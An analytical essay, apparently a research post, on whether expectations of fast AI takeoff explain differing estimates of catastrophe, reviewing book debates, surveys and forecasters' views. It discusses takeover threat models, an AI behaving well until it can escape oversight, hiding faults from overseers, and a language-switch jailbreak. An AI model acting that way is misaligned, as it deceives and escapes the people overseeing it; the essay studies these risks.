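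Automation therefore speeds up progress and weakens oversight, so faster progress and weaker oversight would tend to occur together even if neither caused the other. A government that slowed the explosion by limiting the supply of chips would give people more time to react, but it wouldn't put them back in charge of the research.

### Small leads that become decisive

Governments, companies and courts can restrain one another only while none of them can vastly outthink the rest. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that the best openly available models are four months behind the best closed ones. If progress became ten times as fast and the gap stayed at four months, the leader would be ahead by the equivalent of 40 months of progress at today's pace. A state with a modest lead in military research might then gain a decisive strategic advantage, for example in cyberspace.

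Rivals might see the leader's advantage coming and strike first, so a fast takeoff could start a war even if the leader never meant to use that advantage. There are dangers within countries too. People with secret access to the best systems could use them to persuade key officials. In the longer run, a government that had automated its work would need fewer people's cooperation to seize or keep power.

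Faster AI progress doesn't necessarily give the leader more power over its rivals. Better AI doesn't immediately lead to better weapons, because engineers still need experiments, specialised materials and supply chains. Rivals may copy the leader's methods quickly enough to stay close. Some AI abilities also help defenders more than attackers, which would make the situation more stable.

Only some definitions of p(doom) include a dictator using perfectly obedient AI to permanently take power from everyone else.

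### Whether people would respond to warning shots

A slow takeoff leaves more time between the first AI failure that frightens people and the first that they can't survive. Five years between the two would give a parliament time to pass a law and later amend it, while five weeks would probably be too short even for a hearing.

Kraus expects visible disruption before superintelligence, such as job losses, deepfake scams and perhaps bioterrorism, which could push governments to act. Yudkowsky and Soares reply in their book's online supplement that "humanity isn't great at responding to shocks". Kraus says this claim would need a book of its own.

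In *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Zvi Mowshowitz said in 2025, before the Hugging Face attack, that people were already ignoring clear warning shots. After the attack, Chan and colleagues found that mandatory reporting rules still didn't properly cover how AI companies use AI in their own research. That gap is weak evidence of indifference, since few governments could have changed the law so quickly.

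Extra time for warnings helps only if people respond to them. Suppose each warning has a 10% chance of leading to an effective response, independent of the others. The chance of at least one effective response is then 10% in a fast takeoff with one warning and about 65% (1 − 0.9^10) in a slow takeoff with ten. But the chances probably aren't independent, since a public that has ignored nine incidents may well ignore the tenth. The benefit of a slow takeoff is therefore likely to be smaller than this calculation suggests.

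### The dispute over whether there is only one attempt

If the third reading is right that the case for catastrophe fails without a fast takeoff, then *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* should rely on one. The book first argues that superintelligence is possible and that someone will eventually build it. It then argues that because developers train AI instead of writing it line by line, they can't control which aims it ends up with. Almost any aim would give a superintelligence reasons to acquire resources and remove threats, including people. The book adds that humanity would get only one attempt, because nobody would be left to learn from a failure.

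In *More Was Possible* (2025), a review for the magazine Asterisk, Clara Collier rejects the claim that people will get only one try. She argues that if AI improves continuously, even fairly quickly, they will get more than one, because they can learn from systems similar to the dangerous one. She thinks the book's near-certainty of catastrophe requires a radical discontinuity that makes today's systems useless as a guide. She also points out that Yudkowsky once expected AI to spend almost no time between the intelligence of a village idiot and Einstein's, but it has spent plenty of time there.

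The first version of the review went further, saying that everything in the book depended on an intelligence explosion. Max Harms, who works at MIRI, replied in *Contra Collier on IABIED* that the book's central argument doesn't need one. He pointed to the story in the middle of the book, in which an AI called Sable takes over the world but can't improve itself much until long after people have lost control. The authors chose this plot to show that catastrophe doesn't require rapid self-improvement.

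Harms also said that learning from earlier systems is different from having a second attempt. If astronomers discovered an asteroid on course for Earth, engineers could use everything they knew about spacecraft to deflect it, but they would still have only one attempt. He accepted that a long period with weaker AI would probably improve people's skill at alignment, but said that stopping a weak AI that tries to take over doesn't give anyone real experience with an AI strong enough to succeed.

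In the comments on his post, Collier agreed that her wording about foom had been too extreme, and the current version of her review says "fast takeoff" instead. She stood by her point about discontinuity. In the story, Sable thinks for sixteen hours one night and, as she reads it, ends up with an entirely new ability and desire to escape and take over. One defender replied that earlier models in the story had already had similar thoughts and Sable was only better at acting on them. Collier asked why, in that case, the lessons from those earlier models wouldn't help contain Sable.

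One answer in the same discussion was that oversight can fail after quite a small change. A humourless overseer might control an earnest model but misunderstand its thoughts once it learned sarcasm. In a real example from the book, companies trained language models to refuse requests for methamphetamine recipes in English, and users later found that asking for forbidden content in Portuguese helped them get round the refusals. Neither case involves a leap in intelligence. Collier replied that developers have also fixed many problems, so past failures are a reason for great care but don't prove that the next attempt must fail.

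Harms raises a further possibility, similar to Yudkowsky's point that an AI has reason to behave until it can get away with misbehaving. An AI too weak to take over might not even think about trying, so the first one that could succeed might also be the first to behave dangerously. Tests would then be misleading even in a takeoff that lasted decades and had no discontinuity in capability.

The Hugging Face attack is some evidence against the strict version of this idea. Those agents misbehaved when they were far from able to take over the world, so developers had a chance to study the fault. But the attack doesn't show that every dangerous fault will appear early, especially in an AI that can tell what its overseers are watching.

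Collier also doubts that there is one level of intelligence at which a takeover becomes possible. She expects a wide range of intelligence in which AI is better than human experts but can't defeat humanity by itself. She thinks the outcome in that range depends on how people respond, both on their own and with other AIs. An AI may need slow laboratory experiments to develop a biological weapon, however intelligent it is. If she is right, people could survive several serious takeover attempts and learn from them.

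Kraus similarly argues that the book doesn't justify assuming a clean break between AIs that researchers can study safely and the first AI that could kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares compare relying on tests of weaker systems to expecting a spacecraft to survive near Mars after testing it only on Earth. Kraus suspects they are thinking of a threshold like the one between chimpanzees and humans. Without such a threshold, each generation of AI might help make the next one safe.

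The premises of the book's argument therefore depend on speed to different degrees:

| Premise | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| Someone will eventually build superintelligence | Continued progress, at any speed |
| Developers can't reliably choose its aims | The difficulty of alignment; a long takeoff gives more time to solve it |
| An AI with the wrong aims would seek power | The AI's motives and opportunities, not speed |
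| The first AI able to take over must be safe at the first attempt | A point beyond which people can't recover from a failure |
| Work on earlier AIs won't be enough | A gap between what tests can show and how the dangerous AI behaves, or too little time |

Takeoff speed bears directly on only the second and fifth premises, and both could be true for other reasons. The book's argument can therefore work without a fast takeoff. But without one, the book has to defend the gap between safe tests and real danger on other grounds, and its near-certainty becomes harder to justify. In the discussion beneath his post, Harms agreed that the book doesn't prove that building superintelligence would certainly kill everyone. Collier would agree that the chance of this is unacceptably high.

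### MacAskill's exchange with MIRI

The philosopher Will MacAskill also criticised the book for relying on a discontinuity in AI's abilities, according to Mowshowitz, who thinks the charge is wrong. Rob Bensinger's *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives MIRI's side, comparing steadily improving AI to a general who gets one new soldier a day. The general's army never grows suddenly, but one day it is large enough for a coup, and his good behaviour before then is little evidence of what he will do afterwards. Bensinger thinks slower progress would help only in the way that driving off a 200-foot cliff is better than driving off a 2,000-foot one.

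He also says the book treats today's alignment work as insufficient, not irrelevant. MacAskill answered in the comments that this makes the book's confidence even harder to justify. He argued that researchers may have help from roughly human-level AI and may gain time by keeping untrustworthy systems under control, and he asked how anyone could be so sure that these would still fall short. Another reader asked why anyone should be confident that they would be enough.

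Both questions are fair, but they bear on different conclusions. Arguing that catastrophe is almost certain requires showing that the available remedies will almost certainly fail, while arguing that building superintelligence is too dangerous requires showing only that they might fail.

MacAskill expects full automation of AI research to produce three to five years of progress in one year. He considers massive acceleration the key challenge and wants ways to slow it down. He suggests that he may be more hopeful than some colleagues largely because they expect an even faster intelligence explosion. So he accepts the second reading, that speed raises the risk, but rejects the book's conclusion.

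Bensinger is much more pessimistic but thinks speed matters less. This makes sense if he believes that a slow takeoff would probably end badly too. The higher someone puts the risk in a slow takeoff, the less a fast one can add to it. Someone who puts it at 95%, for example, can add at most five percentage points for a fast takeoff.

### How a slow takeoff could end badly

Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that even incremental AI progress could lead to catastrophe by reducing human influence over the economy, government and other systems that people depend on. Ordinary incentives might be enough to cause this, as companies and governments replaced people with cheaper and more capable machines, even if no AI was openly hostile or seized control.

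*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes one path to catastrophe. AI becomes capable enough for widespread use, and employers replace people with it until most can no longer find paid work and so can't afford what they need to survive. Safety tests on individual models wouldn't prevent this, since every model could work exactly as its developer intended. Most of the remedies would have to come from how society introduces AI and supports people who lose their income.

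A reader who disagreed with Harms argued that gradual change is much safer. If AIs take on more responsibility year by year, developers don't have to get any single system right at the first attempt, and they can correct each generation's faults in the next. This is a good reply to the argument that developers get only one attempt, but it assumes that people will keep the power to make corrections. They might lose it gradually, for example if most investors, companies and government offices came to depend on AI and opposed every attempt to restrict it.

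Whether this would happen is uncertain. Decades of visible decline would give voters many chances to object, and Kulveit and colleagues think people could avoid the outcome with enough research, regulation and international coordination. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of their account and a similar one, notes that both assume uninterrupted progress in AI. A government that can halt or redirect that progress could avoid this outcome. Gradual disempowerment is a coherent account of how a slow takeoff could end in catastrophe, which is enough to cast doubt on the third reading, but it doesn't establish how likely such a catastrophe is.

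A slow takeoff could also prolong other dangers. The best open models lag the best closed ones by about four months, so an ability that appears in one company's model could soon be widely available. Suppose AI that can help with biological weapons arrives before good defences, and each year in between carries a 1% chance of a catastrophic attack. The total risk is about 5% if the gap lasts five years, but about 0.5% if faster progress shortens it to six months. Faster progress reduces this risk only if better AI speeds up the defences, which it might not do for vaccines, for example.

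A slow takeoff may also prolong races between companies or countries. It gives competitors more time to catch up and join the race, and Mowshowitz argues that having several similarly powerful AIs is more dangerous because developers have less room for error and less time to spend on safety. But competitors would also have more time to negotiate an end to the race, so a slow takeoff could raise or lower the overall risk.

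How risky a slow takeoff is depends largely on why it is slow. MacAskill imagines that researchers at the 1956 Dartmouth conference had worked out how to write human-level AI. Computers of the time were far too weak to run it well, so progress would have depended on building better ones, which is slower and easier to control than improving software. He similarly leans towards thinking that somewhat faster AI progress now would be mildly good, because the intelligence explosion would begin while chips were scarcer, which would make it slower, and because society would recognise the problem sooner.

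A reader answered that the Dartmouth scenario would probably have been a disaster, because the explosion would have begun before anyone had thought about alignment, and people might have gradually lost control after a couple of decades. Both sides may be partly right. Scarce computers would have slowed the takeoff, but people would have been less prepared for it, and the extra years might not have made up for that.

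### How much of the disagreement speed can explain

The effect of speed on risk also limits how much of the disagreement about p(doom) can come from beliefs about speed. Take two invented forecasters who both think a fast takeoff would be more dangerous than a slow one:

| | Chance of a fast takeoff | Risk if fast | Risk if slow | p(doom) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 80% | 60% | 40% | 56% |
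| Forecaster B | 20% | 30% | 10% | 14% |

A's total probability of catastrophe is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56, and B's is 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.14. A is more pessimistic and also expects a fast takeoff, so a survey of these two would support the first reading of the claim. From the totals alone, a reader might conclude that they disagree about catastrophe because they disagree about speed.

But if A adopted B's view of speed and changed nothing else, A's p(doom) would fall only to 44% (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.4). If B adopted A's view of speed, B's p(doom) would rise only to 26% (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.1). Either change closes 12 points of the 42-point gap. The other 30 points remain because A thinks both kinds of takeoff are far more dangerous than B does. If A became certain that takeoff would be slow, A would still put the risk at 40%.

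If someone changes their probability of a fast takeoff, their p(doom) changes by that amount multiplied by the difference between the risks they assign to fast and slow takeoff. For both A and B, that is 0.6 × 0.2, or 12 percentage points. Beliefs about speed can therefore explain a large gap in p(doom) only if people disagree strongly about how fast takeoff will be and also think speed greatly affects the risk.

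Two other forecasters might meet both conditions. Suppose they agree that the risk is 65% in a fast takeoff and 5% in a slow one, but one gives a fast takeoff an 80% chance and the other 20%. Their p(doom)s are 53% and 17%, and the whole 36-point gap comes from their beliefs about speed. These overall estimates are close to those of A and B, so a survey would need questions about both conditional risks to tell the two pairs apart.

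Even those answers wouldn't show how much slowing a takeoff would reduce the risk. A forecaster might give a low risk for slow takeoffs because she thinks they would happen mostly where governments are competent and cooperate. In that case, much of the safety comes from the governments, and a takeoff that was slow only because chips were scarce could carry considerably more risk than her estimate.

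## What surveys show about takeoff beliefs and p(doom)

AI Impacts has asked AI researchers about both takeoff and catastrophe since 2016, but it has reported the answers separately, and nobody appears to have published the correlation between them. The available evidence is therefore two sets of averages and several surveys on related subjects.

### What researchers expect after human-level AI

AI Impacts surveys people who have recently published in leading AI conferences and journals. Its paper *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists 352 respondents for 2016, 738 for 2022, 2,778 for 2023 and 1,580 for the fourth round, in December 2024. Each person gets a random selection of the questions, so only 213 to 386 people answered each takeoff question in the first three rounds.

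*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) quotes the main takeoff question, which presents the argument that if AI systems do nearly all research and development, improvements in AI will speed up technological progress, including progress in AI itself. According to the argument, this loop could make technological progress more than ten times as fast in less than five years. Respondents then say how likely they think the argument is to be "broadly correct". Other questions cover the 2 years and the 30 years after HLMI, when machines beat people at every task. The table gives median answers, with the number of respondents in brackets.

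| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The explosion argument is broadly correct | 41–60% (232) | 41–60% (386) | 41–60% (299) |
| Explosive technological progress 2 years after HLMI | 20% (225) | 20% (339) | 20% (298) |
| Explosive technological progress 30 years after HLMI | 80% (225) | 80% (339) | 80% (297) |
| AI vastly better than humans 2 years after HLMI | 10% (213) | 10% (371) | 10% (281) |
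| AI vastly better than humans 30 years after HLMI | 50% (214) | 60% (371) | 60% (282) |

Individual researchers disagreed widely about how likely the explosion argument was to be correct, although the median answer was "about even" (41–60%). *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that in 2016 only 12% of respondents put the chance above 80%, while 26% put it at 20% or below. In rounded figures, half chose one of the two categories below "about even", so the median only just reached the middle category. Grace and colleagues conclude that the median participant across the surveys didn't expect a rapid acceleration but took the possibility seriously.

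The question about AI becoming vastly better than humans is the closest to Bostrom's measure of takeoff. The median answers were a 10% chance that this happens within 2 years of HLMI and a 60% chance that it happens within 30. A straight line between those two points reaches 50% at about 24 years, and a line on a logarithmic time scale reaches it at about 17. Both estimates are roughly a slow takeoff by Bostrom's classification, with a 40% chance that it takes longer than 30 years. The calculation treats the medians as one person's forecast, so it is only a rough guide to what a typical researcher believes.

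The starting point also matters because some respondents may take "every task" to include physical work such as wiring a house. Someone who expects AI to master science years before wiring could believe that most of the takeoff will be over by the time HLMI arrives, and the survey gives them no good way to report that belief.

Researchers also seem slightly more willing to accept the explosion argument than to forecast the explosion itself. Interpolating between the 2-year and 30-year answers with the same two methods gives a 26% to 40% chance of explosive progress within five years of HLMI, somewhat below the 41–60% for the argument. One possible reason is that respondents can accept the argument, which is only that the loop "could" have this effect, without expecting it to happen.

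Between 2022 and 2023, AI researchers as a group came to expect HLMI much sooner, but they didn't expect a faster takeoff after it. The forecast date for HLMI moved from 2060 to 2047, while none of the takeoff medians changed. AI Impacts had expanded its sample from two publication venues to six, but researchers from the original two gave much the same answers as everyone else.

### What they say about extinction

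In 2023, AI Impacts randomly gave each respondent one of three versions of a question about human extinction. All three also counted "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", so they match the broader definition of p(doom).

| Cause or period in the question | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
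| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The group that considered only catastrophes caused by people's inability to control advanced AI gave higher estimates than the group that considered any catastrophe from AI advances. These estimates are inconsistent, because the first kind of catastrophe is included in the second and can't be more likely. The means differ by 3.2 percentage points, about 2.7 times the standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Naming a specific cause probably makes a catastrophe easier to imagine. If so, describing a fast takeoff just before asking about extinction might by itself raise a survey's extinction estimates.

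The effect can be far larger among people without technical training. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed nearly a million-fold depending on how the researchers asked. The graduates gave much lower figures after seeing the odds of other rare events. AI researchers may be less suggestible, but the difference between 5% and 10% is still too small to read much into.

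AI Impacts published the fourth round of its survey in September 2026, almost two years after collecting the answers. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article on the results, reports that the median answer to the general extinction question doubled from 5% to 10%. The mean rose much less, to 18.3%. Respondents tend to give round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when a small share of them change their minds. Across all three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance, just enough to put the median at 10%. In 2023 that share was between 41% and 51%, depending on the version.

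The forecast date for HLMI moved to 2042. Portfolio gives no new figures for the takeoff questions, so the new extinction estimates are best compared with the 2023 answers to those questions.

AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations for this round and analysed 1,580 responses. It thinks researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences it recruits from. This could distort the takeoff answers more than the others, since these researchers have the most experience with AI doing AI research. The bias could go in either direction, because that experience might persuade someone that the feedback loop of AI improving AI is strong or that it keeps stalling.

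### Why the medians don't settle the question

Three researchers might put the chance of an intelligence explosion at 10%, 50% and 90%, and the chance of extinction at 1%, 5% and 40%. The medians would be 50% and 5% however the two sets of answers were paired. If the researcher who gave 90% for an explosion also gave 40% for extinction, the survey would support the claim that fast-takeoff believers are more pessimistic. If the researcher who gave 10% for an explosion gave 40% for extinction, it might support the opposite claim.

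The medians suggest that the typical researcher also worries about takeoffs that last longer than two years. Suppose someone gives a 10% chance to AI becoming vastly better than humans within two years of HLMI, and a 10% chance to catastrophe, the latest median. All the danger could come from two-year takeoffs only if every one of them ended in catastrophe. If only half of them did, they would account for five of the ten percentage points. The other five would come from slower takeoffs, which would then carry a risk of about 5.6% (0.05/0.9).

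If all the risk came from two-year takeoffs, those takeoffs would have to carry a 50% risk to produce the 2023 median of 5%. That is possible but a stretch. The same answers fit a 5% risk at every speed equally well.

The typical researcher may not matter most, however, because pessimistic respondents have a large influence on any correlation between takeoff beliefs and p(doom). In the fourth round, 26% of respondents gave at least a 25% chance of catastrophe. Nearly all of them might expect a fast takeoff, or they might hold the same range of views on takeoff as everyone else. A median for the whole group can't distinguish between these possibilities.

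A high p(doom) also doesn't necessarily make someone a pessimist. In 2023, 64% of respondents gave some probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes from HLMI. Among those who thought good outcomes more likely than bad, 48% still gave at least a 5% chance to something as bad as extinction. Someone who expects explosive change may well think that both extremes are more likely than a modest improvement. In that case, belief in a fast takeoff would go with both a higher p(doom) and higher hopes.

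### The correlation nobody has published

In the 2023 survey, at least 158 people both answered a question about extinction and rated the intelligence explosion argument. Of the 2,778 participants, 2,637 answered one of the three extinction questions and 299 rated the argument. Even if all 141 people who didn't answer an extinction question were among those 299, the other 158 did both.

The true overlap is probably much closer to 299, because AI Impacts assigned all participants two questions that covered extinction-level outcomes. One asked them to divide 100% among five long-run effects of HLMI, from extremely good to extremely bad. It received 2,704 answers, so at least 225 people both rated the explosion argument and gave a probability for an extremely bad outcome.

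Nobody appears to have published a cross-tabulation of respondents' answers about takeoff speed and extinction. Grace and colleagues compare respondents by background and by how much they have thought about AI risk, and Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts has spot-checked the data, but neither reports the correlation between the two answers for the full sample.

The correlation between takeoff beliefs and p(doom) would be worth knowing. A correlation coefficient, r, runs from −1 to 1, with zero meaning no linear relationship. If r were 0.2 among the 158 people who certainly answered both questions, the 95% interval would run from about 0.05 to 0.35. With the same r among all 299, it would run from about 0.09 to 0.31. Either sample could reveal a moderate link, but neither could reliably distinguish a very weak link from none.

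The question about the chance that AI is vastly better than humans within two years of HLMI measures belief in a fast takeoff more directly than the question about the explosion argument. A respondent might find that argument broadly correct and still expect the necessary automation to take decades after HLMI. At least 140 people answered both the two-year question and an extinction question.

A correlation between expecting a fast takeoff and giving a high p(doom) would still need careful interpretation. According to Grace and colleagues, participants who have thought more about AI risks seem to give higher probabilities of catastrophe. They may also have read more about intelligence explosions and come to find them more plausible. Their reading alone could then produce the correlation. Comparing respondents who have thought equally about the subject would remove part of this effect.

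### Timelines and risk among AI safety leaders

The nearest published correlation concerns timelines and comes from a much smaller group. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders in existential risk, surveyed the attendees, and 59 agreed to let them share the answers. The median respondent gave a 25% chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, and the mean was 34%. The median date for an even chance of AGI was 2033, with AGI defined as AI able to fully automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy.

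People who expected AGI sooner tended to give a higher risk (r = −0.25), but AGI dates account for only about 6% of the variance in the risk estimates. With 59 people, the 95% interval runs from roughly −0.48 to 0.01, so the true relationship could be fairly strong or absent. If the AGI dates had a standard deviation of about four years, expecting AGI one year earlier would go with a risk estimate about 1.5 percentage points higher. Individual risk estimates ranged from 5% to 95%.

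The 0.25 correlation between short timelines and high risk can't substitute for the missing correlation between belief in a fast takeoff and high risk. Even if short timelines and belief in a fast takeoff had a correlation of 0.5, which would be high for opinions of this kind, the missing correlation could mathematically be anything from −0.71 to 0.96.

The leaders are also an unusual group because they chose to work on existential risk. As one would expect, their median risk estimate is two and a half times that of the AI researchers in the fourth AI Impacts survey. *Existential risk from AI survey results* reports an earlier survey of people working on long-term risks from AI. According to a comment on it, that survey's estimates were also notably higher than those in three previous anonymous surveys with somewhat similar questions. One critic of the 2026 survey complained that the organisers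 had invited people partly because they agreed with a particular cluster of ideas, and had then presented the results as the views of the field's leaders. An organiser replied that this was fair for an event about existential risk, but thought the critic overstated the influence of the event's agenda and reading list.

Selection can also change the correlation. Someone who expects AGI in 2060 would probably work on the problem only if she thought the danger was great, while someone who expects it in 2028 might join even if she thought the danger was moderate, because the matter seems urgent. The survey would then include few people who expect both late AGI and low risk, even if such people are common elsewhere. This would make the link between short timelines and high risk look weaker than it is in the wider population.

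Respondents didn't agree on what they were estimating. One put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, and didn't consider disempowerment necessarily bad. Another didn't count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it, even if no present-day humans were left. Such differences add noise, which usually pulls a correlation towards zero.

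In another sign of a link with timelines, survey respondents who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards spending more on preventing a takeover by misaligned AI, while those who expected it later leaned substantially towards spending less. But the answers are about changes to current spending, and somebody could think the danger is grave and still want less spent on it because it already gets more than its share.

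### What divides the worried from the sceptical

Two studies looked more directly for the causes of disagreement. Severin Field's 2025 survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI experts about common AI safety arguments and objections. Their answers fell into two clusters, one viewing AI as a tool that people can control and the other as an agent that they might not be able to control. The least worried experts were also the least familiar with AI safety concepts. Only 21% of all respondents had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AIs with very different goals would seek some of the same things, such as staying switched on.

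Field's clusters differ in what people think AI will be like, not in how quickly they expect it to improve. Someone could think of AI as an uncontrollable agent and still expect it to take thirty years to surpass humanity. The clusters do suggest that opinions about AI tend to go together. A general factor of doom would explain this, but so would two groups that had each worked out a consistent theory.

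For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger and tried to find out what would change their minds. The median worried participant gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the median sceptic gave 0.12%. Most of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with excellent records on other forecasting questions.

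The two sides spent weeks looking for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would bring their estimates closer together. One of the best they found was whether independent evaluators would conclude that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid deactivation. On average, they expected the answer to close about 5% of the gap, or one percentage point out of twenty. Neither side changed its estimate much during the project.

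The question was about what AI will be able to do by 2030, when the interval between AGI and superintelligence may not have begun. Beliefs about that interval could explain much of the remaining 95% of the disagreement, or none of it, so takeoff speed may explain more than 5%.

Another result from the project suggests that pace, in a broad sense, matters. Asked about the next thousand years, the median sceptic gave a 30% chance that AI would do severe harm to humanity, and the median worried participant gave 40%. This question covered a broader range of harms, including very low well-being and a large fall in population as well as extinction, so its figures can't be compared directly with the earlier ones. Even so, many of the sceptics apparently didn't think advanced AI was safe, but expected anything so drastic to take far longer than the worried participants expected. This is the best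 evidence in these studies that beliefs about speed and beliefs about risk go together, although it comes from only 22 people, whom the institute chose because they disagreed, and it doesn't separate timelines from takeoff speed.

### Surveys about faster progress and self-improving AI

AI Impacts also surveys researchers about speed, but it asks which rate of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, not which rate they expect. In 2023, 38% preferred faster progress than at present and 35% preferred slower. In the fourth round, 34% preferred each, and the share preferring "much slower" progress rose from 5% to 9%.

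If nearly all researchers believed that speed causes catastrophe, more of them would presumably want to slow down. But the question is about current progress, and someone can want faster progress now because they fear a fast takeoff later. MacAskill leans this way.

A panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute asks experts about "rapid" AI progress by 2030. The experts estimated how many of their fellow panellists would say in 2030 that a rapid scenario best matched reality, and the average answer was 23%. The institute first reported this as the probability of the scenario. Readers of the panel's announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, pointed out the mistake, and the announcement records that the institute later changed the wording. Even a true probability would describe how far AI gets by 2030, not how quickly it goes from human level to superintelligence.

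Few researchers name existential risk as their main concern about AI when they can give any answer they like. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam describes a survey of more than 4,000 researchers by a team at University College London, and answers the title question with "Our survey suggests not". Portfolio reports that only 3% of them named existential risk as their main concern. This is compatible with the AI Impacts results, because a researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 10% may still worry more about deepfakes, which are already here. The 3% figure measures priorities and should not be compared with a p(doom).

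In one of the smallest surveys, the news site Cybernews came closest to asking about self-improvement and danger together. It questioned 103 researchers in October 2026, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Of these, 30% found it very plausible that an AI able to improve itself would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, 33% found it somewhat plausible, and 8% found it not at all plausible.

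These answers combine a belief about when self-improving AI will arrive with a belief about how dangerous it would be. A researcher who considers it deadly but twenty years away should say that a major risk within five years is implausible. Respondents also disagreed widely about what already exists, since 26% believed AI was already capable of recursive self-improvement. For them, the question was about systems in use today, which have not caused an intelligence explosion.

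People can also find a danger plausible without expecting it. Of the respondents, 48.5% thought AI would have a good effect on humanity in the long run. Since about 64% found the danger from self-improving AI at least somewhat plausible, at least one in ten must have held both opinions.

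## What individual positions show, and what could explain a link

People who have written about both takeoff speed and the risk of catastrophe combine their views on the two in different ways. Yudkowsky expects a sudden takeoff and near-certain catastrophe, and because he is so well known, those two views can seem to go together.

### Nine people who have stated both views

Four of the nine people in the table gave their views on risk in interviews with AI Impacts in 2019. Rohin Shah, one of the four, summarised the interviews in his Alignment Newsletter. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, gave his forecasts in *My AI Opinions* (2026). Buck Shlegeris, who studies how to keep untrustworthy AI under control, gave his forecasts in an online exchange in 2026.

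| Person and year | Takeoff | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky (2021, 2025) | Probably sudden, with little economic change beforehand | Catastrophe near-certain if anyone builds superintelligence |
| Byrnes (2023, 2025) | Radically superhuman AI plausibly within two years of researchers learning to build a new, brain-like kind of AI | Much closer to expecting "foom and doom" than most safety researchers; no figure |
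| Shlegeris (2026) | Similar to the AI Futures Project's model of the time from weak AGI to superintelligence | About 35% for an AI takeover within ten years |
| MacAskill (2025) | Three to five years of AI progress in one year, once AI does all AI research | Rejects near-certain catastrophe; no figure |
| Alexander (2026) | Median of 4 years from AGI (able to do 90% of knowledge work) to AI smarter than the top geniuses in 90% of fields, and 10 years to AI that could produce a century of technology in a year | 20% that the first AIs people can no longer stop will want to eliminate humanity |
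| Christiano (2019, 2021) | About a one-in-three chance of a fast takeoff, judged by world output | AI lowers the expected value of the future by about 10% |
| Shah (2019) | Gradual much more likely than discontinuous | About 10% for an existential catastrophe without extra work by longtermists (people who give priority to the long-run future) |
| Gleave (2019) | Leans towards slow, judged by world output; a discontinuity is extremely unlikely | 60–70% that advanced AI poses a significant risk of harm without extra safety work |
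| Hanson (2008, 2019) | Gradual and spread across many participants | Worth the attention of perhaps a hundred people for now; no figure |

Soares and Yudkowsky's book doesn't show how fast a takeoff Soares expects, because they deliberately left rapid self-improvement out of its central story. Davidson's model gives detailed odds for takeoff but none for catastrophe. In the Future of Life Institute Podcast's *Tom Davidson on How Quickly AI Could Automate the Economy*, however, he discusses why fast automation would be risky.

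The figures in the last column measure different things, so they can't be used to rank these people. Christiano's 10% is a share of the future's expected value, which can be much lower than the probability of catastrophe. Suppose the world is equally likely to be robust or fragile. If it is robust, its future is worth 100 units and the risk from AI is 10%. If it is fragile, other dangers leave its future worth 1 unit and the risk from AI is 90%. The probability of an AI catastrophe is then 50%, but AI destroys only about 11% of the expected value, because nearly all the value is in the robust world. A commenter on the newsletter compared this to falling from a 90-storey building, where most of the expected value lies in the cases where a net happens to catch you, but you will almost certainly die. By 2023 Christiano also saw a good chance of bad futures without extinction, so the 2019 figure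 is a poor guide to his p(doom).

Alexander calls his 20% a p(doom), but it leaves out some outcomes that others would count. If the first unstoppable AIs don't eliminate humanity, he gives a 30% chance that something else permanently curtails human potential, such as a dictatorship or a war on the way to superintelligence. The combined risk is about 44% (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3). Shlegeris gives a 35% chance of AI takeover, and he mostly agrees with an estimate that a takeover would lead to human extinction about 25% of the time. Counting only extinction through takeover would therefore lower his figure to about 9%.

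Several people in the table break the expected pattern. MacAskill expects a large acceleration and considers it the central problem, yet he is far more hopeful than Yudkowsky. Shlegeris holds views close to those of the AI Futures Project, whose best-known scenario describes an intelligence explosion month by month, but he also puts the risk well below near-certainty. His figure covers only the next ten years, so his estimate of the total risk could be higher.

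Conversely, Alexander's median of ten years from AGI to extreme superintelligence is long compared with the months that many people now mean by a fast takeoff, but his broader estimate of a permanently bad outcome is close to even. He is hard to classify, because he gives a 25% chance that AI passes the top human geniuses within a year of AGI and a 25% chance that this takes more than ten years. Gleave leans towards a slow takeoff, but in 2019 he still thought that without extra safety work, AI would more likely than not pose a significant risk of harm, which is a lower bar than extinction. In his median case, that work would lower the probability to 30–40%.

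Even Shah is an optimist only by comparison with other safety researchers. His 10% equals the median answer AI researchers gave in the fourth AI Impacts survey, which asked about a somewhat broader outcome.

### Gradual progress as a reason for optimism

AI Impacts chose its 2019 interviewees because they were relatively optimistic about AI being developed safely. The five were Christiano, Shah, Hanson, Gleave and the computer scientist Ernest Davis. Bergal (2020) reports in *Takeaways from safety by default interviews* that all five seemed to expect a takeoff without a discontinuity. They differed in how much weight they gave this expectation.

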